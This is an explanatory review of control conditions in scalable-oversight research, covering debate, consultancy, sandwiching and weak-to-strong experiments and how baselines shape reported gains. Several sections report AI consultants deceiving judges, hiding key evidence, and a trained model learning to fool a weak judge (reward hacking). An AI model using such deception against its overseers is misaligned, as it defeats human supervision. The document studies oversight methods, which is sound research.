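# Control conditions in scalable oversight and weak-to-strong experiments

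## What oversight experiments compare, and why the control matters

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, could supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. It is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever got high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Where they can't, training rewards answers that merely look good, and the problem doesn't show up in the ratings.

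*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) gave an early example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on text that covered more about symptoms and remedies than most people on Reddit know, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Someone who knows less about medicine than that text covered will find it hard to get the model's best advice, and just as hard to tell whether they have it.

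Researchers test a proposed oversight method by measuring how well supervision works with and without it, and reporting the difference. The condition without the method is the control, or baseline. A given method can be compared against many possible controls, which produce different scores, so the size of a reported gain depends on the control as much as on the method.

### Two families of experiment

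In one family of experiments, a judge gives a final verdict with help from experts, and the experimenter records the judge's accuracy. The judge is a weaker human or model, and the experts are people or models with some advantage over the judge in knowledge or skill. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two experts argue for opposing answers. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, so the honest expert wins more often than not. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most studies the experimenter assigns that answer, and it is correct half the time.

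The other family of experiments uses a weaker model's labels rather than arguments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to serve as the weak supervisor. This model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels and tested it against the correct answers. A student that only copied its supervisor would match the supervisor's score, so a higher score means the student has generalised past some of the errors. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels, as a reference for how well the student could have done.

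Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treats the two as approaches to one problem. Scalable oversight aims to strengthen the overseer until ordinary training works again, while weak-to-strong generalization aims to get the student to learn the right thing from an overseer who stays weak. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* makes the related point that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly.

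### Sandwiching

Both kinds of experiment need someone who knows the right answers when the supervisor does not. In Cotra's design, called sandwiching, the researcher picks a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looks for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. People who speak only English might do the same for a model that translates into French, perhaps with the help of a dictionary.

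*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a protocol. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts, not even existing written material. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs the task reliably, and then the experts check the result. Excluding the experts until the end imitates a future in which no expert exists, and their check lets researchers learn from mistakes that would otherwise appear only in real use.

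Bowman and colleagues relaxed this in two ways for their own experiment. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the answer key of a multiple-choice test replaced the experts. Using an answer key then became common. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did so too, and also replaced the non-expert people with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster.

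The design fails if the supposed non-experts turn out to be experts. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks, and in each group one person working without the model far outscored the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on timed reading comprehension). Both also beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded them, as the sandwiching design requires, and acknowledged that this creates a selection effect. Excluding them also lowered the unaided averages, which serve as the control, by roughly 5 and 8 points.

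Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to a non-expert user who steers a model writing a product requirements document, and measures the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. Its reference point is therefore the expert, whereas most debate studies use the unaided judge.

### Hidden text and the QuALITY dataset

The easiest way to set up a sandwiching experiment is to give the experts a document that the judge can't read. This makes even a clever judge a non-expert. Researchers call this information asymmetry, and the document usually comes from one dataset.

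*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 questions, each with four possible answers, about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The question writers had to read the whole piece before writing. Annotators with no time limit then answered the questions, and a question was kept only if a majority agreed on the answer and found the question unambiguous. Five other annotators saw each question, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most of these five got wrong, almost exactly half of the total. New readers with unlimited time, voting in threes, scored 93.5% on a sample of the full dataset and 89.1% on the HARD questions in that sample.

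Most debate studies cut the four answers to two. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used HARD questions about science-fiction stories and kept the correct answer plus the wrong one that annotators had most often named as the best distractor. General knowledge was little help with questions about fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short verified quotations from the story, which could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used much the same setup with language models as debaters.

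Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two answer choices, compared with 25% with four. Accuracy also depends on how tempting the wrong answers are. In a 2024 study covering nine datasets, Kenton and colleagues generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one, which is probably easier to reject than the most convincing one. Accuracies from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

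Kenton and colleagues also object to relying on hidden text alone, because the lasting gap between people and very capable AI will presumably be one of skill and reasoning as well as access to documents. Other experiments have therefore created the gap differently. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gave the experts, but not the judge, a calculator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) showed the judge the whole problem and the proposed solution, and relied on the judge being a weaker model. These choices change what the control means, because a judge working alone lacks evidence when the text is hidden but lacks only ability when it can see everything.

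### One result, several gains

In a hypothetical experiment, a judge answers questions about a hidden text, each with two possible answers. The judge gets 50% right alone, 60% with a consultant, and 70% after a debate. A full-access judge, who can read the text, gets 90%.

| Comparison | Gain from debate | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and judge alone | 70 − 50 = 20 points | Is a debate better than no help? |
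| Debate and consultancy | 70 − 60 = 10 points | Is a debate better than hearing one expert? |
| Debate, placed between judge alone and full access | (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = half the gap | How much of the accuracy lost by hiding the text does debate restore? |

All of these figures are correct, but none is the single right measure of the gain from debate. Of the 20 points, 10 were already available from a single expert who had read the text, so anyone asking whether the adversarial part of debate is worth adding should look at the other 10. The fraction depends on two references, a floor (here the judge alone) and a ceiling (here the full-access judge), and changes when either one does. Weak-to-strong researchers call this fraction the performance gap recovered. With consultancy as the floor, the same debate would recover a third of the gap.

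Reporting an improvement as a fraction of a gap can also make a small effect look large. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen model as its judge. In the control, the judge read only the solution, while in the debate version it also read a critic's attack on the solution. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the control and 74.7% with debate, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore improved peak accuracy by about 2 points, or 45% of the gap between the control and training on the true answers. The abstract gives the 45%, but later the paper calls the absolute effect small and puts more weight on another finding, that accuracy stays near its peak under debate as training continues but declines in the control.

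Human studies show the same spread. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), lay judges chose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology, read arguments by a strong model, and chose again. Each judge's first answer served as the control. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate's gain is therefore 16 points over the same judges' first answers, 9 points over the consultancy group's final answers, or 19 points if one subtracts the consultancy group's change from the debate group's. The figures differ because the groups started ten points apart. The debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve, so the 9-point figure is a useful check on the 16-point one.

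### What a control is for

Which comparison a paper should emphasize depends on the control's purpose. Some controls are meant to isolate one ingredient, and these should match the method in everything except the part under test. Michael and colleagues wanted to know what an opposing expert adds, so they gave the lone consultant twice the space per turn that each debater had, which kept the amount of argument per round equal. A control of this kind can be quite artificial, since nobody has to want to use it in practice.

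A control can instead represent current practice, in which case realism matters most. The control in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Beating this control means that a developer who switched to debate might get a better model. But the comparison can't show which feature of debate caused the improvement, because the debate version adds a critic, trains one model in two roles and takes more training steps to reach its peak.

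The most demanding purpose of a control is to represent the best available alternative. For weak-to-strong training, that might be a scalable oversight method, which is why Radhakrishnan asks for comparisons across the two families. For a new protocol, it might be debate, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses as its baseline for a format in which experts work through their disagreement together. For a person checking a capable model, it may be simply believing the model, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should test whether an oversight protocol beats this kind of deference.

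Deference is an awkward control, though. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol in which the expert picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this protocol would score very well on judge accuracy while providing no oversight at all. They conclude that accuracy is the wrong measure and propose the "agent score difference":

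ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

*p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the expert argue for it, and *p*(false) is the same probability for the false answer. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, and an expert who wants to be believed does better by telling the truth. Under blind deference both are 1 and the difference is zero. Deference is still a fair control for deciding whether a protocol is worth using on today's mostly truthful models, but it is a poor one for finding out what happens when the expert is trying to mislead.

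One condition rarely serves all of these purposes, and using it for all of them causes problems. Michael and colleagues used consultancy both to isolate the effect of an adversary and to represent a worst case of RLHF. Their consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. This suits the first purpose, because the judge faces the same even odds as in a debate. It suits the second less well because, as they note, a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. Consultancy hardly qualifies as a best alternative, and Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it is likely "a weak baseline to beat".

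Elasky and colleagues used several controls. In the simplest, the judge sees the problem and a proposed answer, which they regard as the closest match to using a bare language model as a source of reward. The next control adds the proposer's defence of its answer, and debate then adds a critic. The proposer can choose which answer to defend, so the control is not weakened by forcing it to argue for a wrong one, and comparing this control with debate isolates the effect of the critic. They report only preliminary tests, with a second, independent consultant, of whether a critic is the best use of the extra computation.

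## The judge answering alone, and the judge with full access

In the simplest control, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and picks one without hearing from the experts. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) call it question answering without the article. Experiments that hide a text from the judge usually add a full-access judge, who can read it. Khan and colleagues treat the full-access judge's score as a reasonable upper bound on what a judge without the text could achieve.

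The two conditions use the same judge and change only what it can read, so the gap between their scores measures how much the text helps that judge. A language model may have seen a story during training, and would then answer questions about it well without help. If researchers didn't measure the judge-alone score, they would credit the debate for what the judge already knew.

Beating the judge alone is still weak evidence for debate in particular. A judge in a debate reads hundreds of extra words, sees quotations from the text and hears both sides, and the comparison doesn't show which of these improved the judge's answers.

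### Large gains with a hidden text

The best-known results of this kind were published by Khan and colleagues in February 2024. Their debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. For each argument, the model wrote sixteen versions and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with the same total limit of 900 words. The judges were language models in one set of trials and people in another. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, selecting them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers, without using the answer key.

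| Condition | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy, assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full text | 92.5% | 89% (borrowed from the dataset's authors) |

Debate scored 28 points above the judge alone for both model and human judges. It scored 22 points above consultancy for model judges but only 10 points above it for human judges, who did much better than the models with a single adviser. Debate therefore seems to help people and models equally when compared with the judge alone, but seems to help models about twice as much when compared with consultancy.

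The scores in the human column come from different trials, because people remember questions and the researchers couldn't put the same ones to the same judges in every condition. The debate and consultancy scores come from 953 judgments on 47 questions, and the judge-alone score comes from a later trial with 480 judgments on 24 questions. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that some batches of questions may have been harder than others. Across their human trials with GPT-4 debaters, which also varied the prompts and word limits, debate accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. A difference in batches could account for a few of the 28 points, but hardly for most of them.

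The 89% is more of a problem. Khan and colleagues didn't run a full-access condition with their own judges, and took the figure from Pang and colleagues' work on the HARD questions in QuALITY. The readers behind the 89% chose among four answers, while Khan's judges chose between two. Khan and colleagues had also kept only questions that every untimed reader in the original dataset had answered correctly, so they expected the true figure for their questions to be higher than 89%. One difference favors the readers, since the 89% is their score when voting in threes and the 88% for human debate is for single judges. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, debate accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. A method can't exceed a real ceiling by that much, so the one-point gap in the table is very weak evidence that human debate is almost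 as good as reading the story.

### Why the floor is so low

A score of 48% on questions with two answers is about what guessing would produce, and the design makes such a score likely. The stories are science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so general knowledge helps little. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every untimed reader had answered it correctly, fewer than half of the timed readers had, and readers thought that answering it required some context from the story. They then paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. The untimed readers' success keeps the full-access score high, while the other choices lower the judge-alone score. The gap between the two scores is therefore very wide, and almost any true information about the story will help the judge.

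This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a judge can extract the truth from two experts who disagree, but the 28 points don't measure how much debate would improve a judge who already knew something. Hiding a text also doesn't always leave the judge uninformed. One of the tasks Kenton and colleagues used, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The judge can't see the article, but a language model has probably picked up many of the facts elsewhere, and Kenton and colleagues note that the article may be unnecessary.

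It is unclear how much of the gain comes from argument. In both studies, software checked the experts' quotations against the text and marked the ones that matched. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse when the experts could argue but not quote, because it was easier to lie. Judges did best when they saw only quotations, with no argument. Kenton and colleagues take this to suggest that the checked quotations contribute more than the debating to the judges' accuracy on QuALITY. They add that people overseeing a very capable AI may not have such a tool.

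On that reading, much of debate's lead over the judge alone comes from having two well-informed debaters pick out passages for a judge who can't see the book. Competition might still improve the search, since each debater has a reason to find what the other leaves out. To test this, researchers could give the judge an equal number of quotations chosen by an ordinary search tool. The judge-alone condition can't test it because its judge gets no quotations.

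### Nine tasks and four judges

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the pattern held beyond one dataset by sampling 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see: QuALITY, BoolQ, and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the answer as the hidden text. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could. These covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, mathematics, formal logic and the ordinary version of GPQA. The ninth task combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

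Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, played the debaters and the consultant. Three of the judges, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, were weaker than that model, and the fourth was Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The consultant argued every question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

Debate beat this assigned consultancy on all types of task. Against the judge alone, its performance depended on whether the researchers had hidden something.

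| Judge | Debate against judge alone, text hidden | Debate against judge alone, text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice between the two conditions had no effect. Kenton and colleagues argue that the middle two rows matter most, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger expert to learn from. They conclude that debate brings little or no benefit over the judge alone when nothing is hidden from the judge. Even the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence of a benefit, because four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 nearly one time in five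 if debate made no difference to any judge. On the task with images, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, the difference between debate and the judge alone was also unclear (p = 0.11).

Debate never beat the judge who had the text. Even Gemma 7B did better by reading the article than by reading a stronger model's arguments about it. This does limited damage to the case for debate, since nobody would hold a debate about an article that the judge could read. The full-access condition shows how much room for improvement remains. Still, Kenton and colleagues had said that strong evidence for debate would be a significant lead over the judge alone and, where there was a text, ideally a score as good as full access. They reported seeing neither.

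When no information is hidden from the judge, the two reference conditions are the same. The judge answering alone already has everything the experts have, so its score is no longer an artificially low floor. Using the judge alone is then a real alternative to debate, and it takes fewer resources. There is also no separate full-access score to serve as a ceiling, so a researcher who wants a ceiling has to use another measure, such as the stronger model's own accuracy.

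Khan and colleagues had seen signs of this before Kenton's study, when they had GPT-4 debate itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard benchmarks. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the judge did worse than GPT-4 answering directly. They also tried GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, and found no improvement. They reasoned that a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate and use its own knowledge, whereas a judge without the text has to rely on the debaters. Partly for this reason, they recommended hidden-text tasks to other researchers. These tasks were a sensible way to get a measurable effect from the models of the time, but the recommendation also steered later work towards the setting in which the judge-alone control is easiest to beat.

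More recent models do better without a hidden text, at least some of the time. Elasky and colleagues, whose judges assessed a proposed answer with the whole problem in view, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs and made no real difference in the other two. (The points are of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything.)

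In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the proposed answer. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judge also had to check the critic's claims, and in the unsuccessful pairs it tended to summarise them instead. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the idea fits the 2024 results fairly well. Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to gain from debaters of its own ability, and Gemma 7B may have been unable to check what it was told.

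In this kind of experiment, "the judge alone" can mean a judge that solves the problem itself or one that assesses someone else's solution without help. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, solved only 12.5% of the visual puzzles by itself. Subtracting that figure from its score at assessing answers would produce a large but meaningless gain, because only assessment is a yes-or-no task. Elasky and colleagues therefore use the solving score to measure difficulty and the unaided assessment as the control.

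### Untrained judges and untrained debaters

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate despite their results. One of their two reasons was that the comparison may favour the judge-alone control. Developers fine-tune language models on data in which people ask questions and expect answers, and they choose between fine-tuning methods partly by how well the models answer benchmark questions. Judges are therefore much more used to answering questions alone than to judging debates.

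Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about formal logic in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, had reached the wrong verdict. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Khan and colleagues, in experiments where the judge could not read the source text, improved GPT-3.5 as a judge by fine-tuning it on 569 examples from debates between people. They also raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points by first showing it a few judged debates. But Kenton and colleagues gave their judges up to six examples and saw no significant improvement. A fair test would also have to give some training to the control, the judge answering alone, because where nothing is hidden, practice on similar questions might improve the judge's own answers as much as its verdicts on debates.

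The other reason is that the debaters in both 2024 studies had only been instructed to debate, not trained to do it. Debate is meant to be a way of training models, and in theory, accurate verdicts can be expected only once training has taught the debaters to play well. Kenton and colleagues regard tests without this training as a proxy for what would happen in training, and a sensible first check. Their own results weren't especially encouraging, since letting debaters choose the most persuasive of four arguments did not make the judges noticeably more accurate.

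Researchers have since trained debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that this improved judge accuracy, after earlier attempts had produced no significant improvement. In the 2026 mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, the model in training increasingly fooled a judge that had no critic, and adding an opponent reduced the problem.

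The judge-alone scores from 2024 measure how often a judge is right about a fixed set of questions, with wrong answers that weren't optimised against that judge. When the judge supervises training, the model learns to make more of the mistakes the judge misses. A judge that does well alone on a benchmark may therefore be a poor supervisor, and debate could be useful even if it doesn't improve benchmark accuracy. The 2024 results neither support nor contradict this.

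### The judge's first answer as the control

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used each judge's answer before the debate as the control, instead of a separate group. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten subjects such as nuclear fusion and 3D printing of organs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Participants rated their confidence in both answers, and those in the consultancy group could question the consultant.

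The first answer shows what judges knew beforehand, as a separate judge-alone group would, but it also shows who changed their mind. Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 19 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Of the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. People corrected their mistakes about equally often in the two groups, but many people in the consultancy group were also talked out of correct answers, which average scores alone would not have shown. Consultancy still raised people's confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

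The model judges gave mixed results. Without any special instructions, they answered most questions correctly before reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading them, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Consultancy, also tested with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate had no clear advantage over it.

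High starting scores leave little room for improvement, so Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. This lowered the average first answer to about 50% accuracy, similar to a judge without the text in Khan's study. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points from debate, while the other three commercial models changed little. But a model instructed to believe something false differs from a judge who has never seen the evidence. When told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly only 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Carro and colleagues note that it may have been following its instructions, since the prompt asked the model both to keep to its assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

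### What a before-and-after comparison misses

The second answer can differ from the first because of anything that happens between them, or by chance. The main debate group started at 41.3%, and a group of 92 people guessing at random would land at least that far from 50% about one time in ten. People who guess badly tend to do better when they guess again, with or without a debate. Two other groups in the same study help show how much this matters, because they read debates in the same way and answered again before discussing the question with others.

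| Group | People | First answer | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The gains are 16, 11 and 4 points, and only the first is statistically significant after correction. Across all three, the share of the 324 people who answered correctly rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. 58 people changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, which is too lopsided to be chance. About 10 points is probably a better estimate of the gain than the 16 in the abstract.

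Even the 10 points include more than the effect of debate. Before the second answer, participants spent several minutes on the subject and read the two claims again, which gave them another chance to notice which was less plausible. Some might have improved just from being asked to think again. The first answer could also have held them back, since people may be reluctant to drop a claim they have just committed to. The study had no group that answered twice without a debate or a consultant in between, so neither effect can be measured.

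The consultancy group is a partial substitute. Its members also spent time on the question and answered twice without improving, which counts against a second look being enough. But a capable model argued for the wrong answer half the time, which could have cancelled out any benefit from thinking longer. The direct comparison is also imprecise. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for debate's 9-point lead in final accuracy runs from roughly −6 to +24. The 19-point difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is significant at the usual threshold before any correction, but the debate group's unusually low starting accuracy contributes to it.

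A separate judge-alone group doesn't control for time, because people who see only a question and two answers can finish in seconds. This matters little when the question is about a story they haven't read, since thinking longer won't tell them what happened in it. It matters much more for claims about science, or for a mathematical solution that the judge can see in full, because a few more minutes might be enough to find the error. Those experiments need a control group that spends as long on the question as the debate judges do, perhaps by reading neutral material as long as the debate.

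## The single adviser with an assigned answer

Assigned consultancy gives a judge who would otherwise work alone an expert's arguments to read and the chance to question that expert. The expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this control in November 2023, and many later debate studies have used some version of it.

### How the first experiment worked

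The judge read the question and its two possible answers, and gave each answer a probability. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. The judge and consultant then took turns. The judge could ask for evidence, ask the consultant to extend a quotation, or argue for the other answer to see how the consultant responded. The judge updated the probabilities each round.

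In the debate condition, each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. The lone consultant's limits were twice as high.

The judge decided when to stop, under this scoring rule:

score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. After two continuations, a judge who is 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, and one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Judges score best on average by reporting what they believe. The length penalty is there because, with unlimited rounds, the experts could quote the whole story and the judge would no longer be a non-expert. Scores determined a judge's place on a leaderboard, but judges were paid by the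 hour.

Michael and colleagues call the control a worst case of RLHF because it deliberately produces misleading answers in half of all sessions. RLHF can produce such answers without anyone intending it, for example when a model learns to tell raters what they already believe. But the control is less severe than RLHF in one respect, because a judge who can cross-examine the expert is more likely to catch a lie than a rater who reads one finished answer.

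### Ten points for people, none for GPT-4

The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both experts and judges. In two further conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts, but the judges were still people.

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
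| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04). The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly zero to 21 points. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference.

The scores look worse than the accuracies. Only human debate beat the −1 that a judge would get by stopping immediately with even odds. The length penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy score, so even without it consultancy judges would have gained nothing on average. These judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they were sometimes very confident when wrong, which the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes heavily.

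Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But the two debaters used more of their allowance, together writing 1,319 characters per round to the consultant's 1,004. Based on these averages and the number of rounds, a debate contained an estimated 89% as much expert text as a consultancy. The reduction in quoted evidence was larger, with debates using 61% as much as consultancies.

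The study had no separate judge-alone group. The judges' opening probabilities, mostly close to 50%, stood in for one. But a judge who gives an answer 52% leans towards it, and such leanings could be right more often than chance. On similar questions, the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues scored 60% alone, so the judges' accuracy without the adviser may have been a little above 50% here too.

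The conditions also differed in timing. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June and added GPT-4 in July. By then, the mix of participants had changed. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was still statistically significant after an adjustment for who was judging, but barely (p = 0.049). The adjustment doesn't account for practice. By June many judges had months of experience with these stories from debates, but they were still learning how to question a consultant.

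### Where the errors came from

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were correct about 88% of the time when the consultant was right. Judges were correct in 84% of debates, which is slightly worse than with a consultant who was right and 24 points better than with one who was wrong. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy therefore comes entirely from the sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong answer.

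Michael and colleagues read the mistaken verdicts, about 25 in each of the two human conditions. In 52% of the mistakes from consultancies, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. Judges developed tactics to draw it out, such as asking for passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. A dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

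GPT-4 was much worse at defending a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. They found that it often gave itself away when they asked about the other answer or requested a summary of the whole story. Debate and consultancy may therefore have tied in good part because GPT-4 lied badly. It also debated poorly and repeated itself. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

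When students replaced GPT-4 as the experts, debate accuracy rose from 78% to 84% and consultancy accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues argue from these results that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as experts become more skilled. However, neither change is statistically significant, and skill was not the only difference between GPT-4 and the students, since GPT-4's developers had trained it to be honest.

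### What trust costs the judge

Let *a* be the rate at which the judge accepts the answer of a consultant who is right, and *b* the rate at which the judge accepts the answer of one who is wrong. The judge is correct when accepting a right consultant or rejecting a wrong one, and each kind of consultant appears half the time. So:

accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

agreement = (*a* + *b*) / 2

Agreement is how often the judge sides with the consultant, whether or not the consultant is right. When agreement is above 50%, the judge is most accurate if they accept every right consultant (*a* = 1) and disagree only with wrong ones. Accuracy is then 150% minus the agreement rate. A judge who agrees 90% of the time can therefore be at most 60% accurate, one who agrees 72% of the time can be at most 78% accurate, and one who always agrees is exactly 50% accurate.

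This makes assigned consultancy easy to beat if the judges are trusting. General trust in experts doesn't have the same effect in a debate, because there is an expert on each side and the judge has to choose between them. Part of debate's lead over consultancy can therefore come from removing the option to defer, even if the debate gives the judge no better understanding of the question. Recchia and colleagues also note that systematic deference in consultancy leads to low accuracy when an experimenter assigns the answers at random. Outside the laboratory, it is often sensible to defer to a source that is usually right, but here the experimenter has made the source wrong half the time.

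The formula also puts an upper limit on how often judges can have deferred to the consultant. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges reached 78% accuracy with a consultant, so they agreed with the consultant at most 72% of the time. Model judges reached 54%, so they could have agreed up to 96% of the time.

### More persuasive consultants, less accurate judges

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the consultant was. They had a second model pick the most convincing argument from a larger or smaller number of versions, or had the consultant revise its argument after criticism. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, became less accurate as the consultants' win rate rose, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This contrast is one of the main empirical arguments for debate, since it suggests that debate, unlike relying on a single adviser, will keep working as models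 improve.

A consultant's win rate is the share of sessions in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over right and wrong assignments. It therefore equals the agreement rate, and the accuracy ceiling falls as it rises. Khan and colleagues drew their trend line with an extra point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, which follows from the definition but was not observed. Debate has no such ceiling, because when a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses each debate, so the average win rate stays at 50% however persuasive the model becomes.

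Accuracy can fall in this way even if the judge gets no worse at telling right consultants from wrong ones. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how convincing each consultant is and agrees if it passes some threshold. Impressions follow a bell curve, and right consultants are on average 1.5 standard deviations more convincing than wrong ones. If every consultant becomes more convincing by the same amount, the effect is the same as making the judge more trusting.

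| Judge's threshold | Accepts right consultant | Accepts wrong consultant | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Lower by 0.75 standard deviations | 93% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| Lower by 1.5 standard deviations | 99% | 77% | 88% | 61% |

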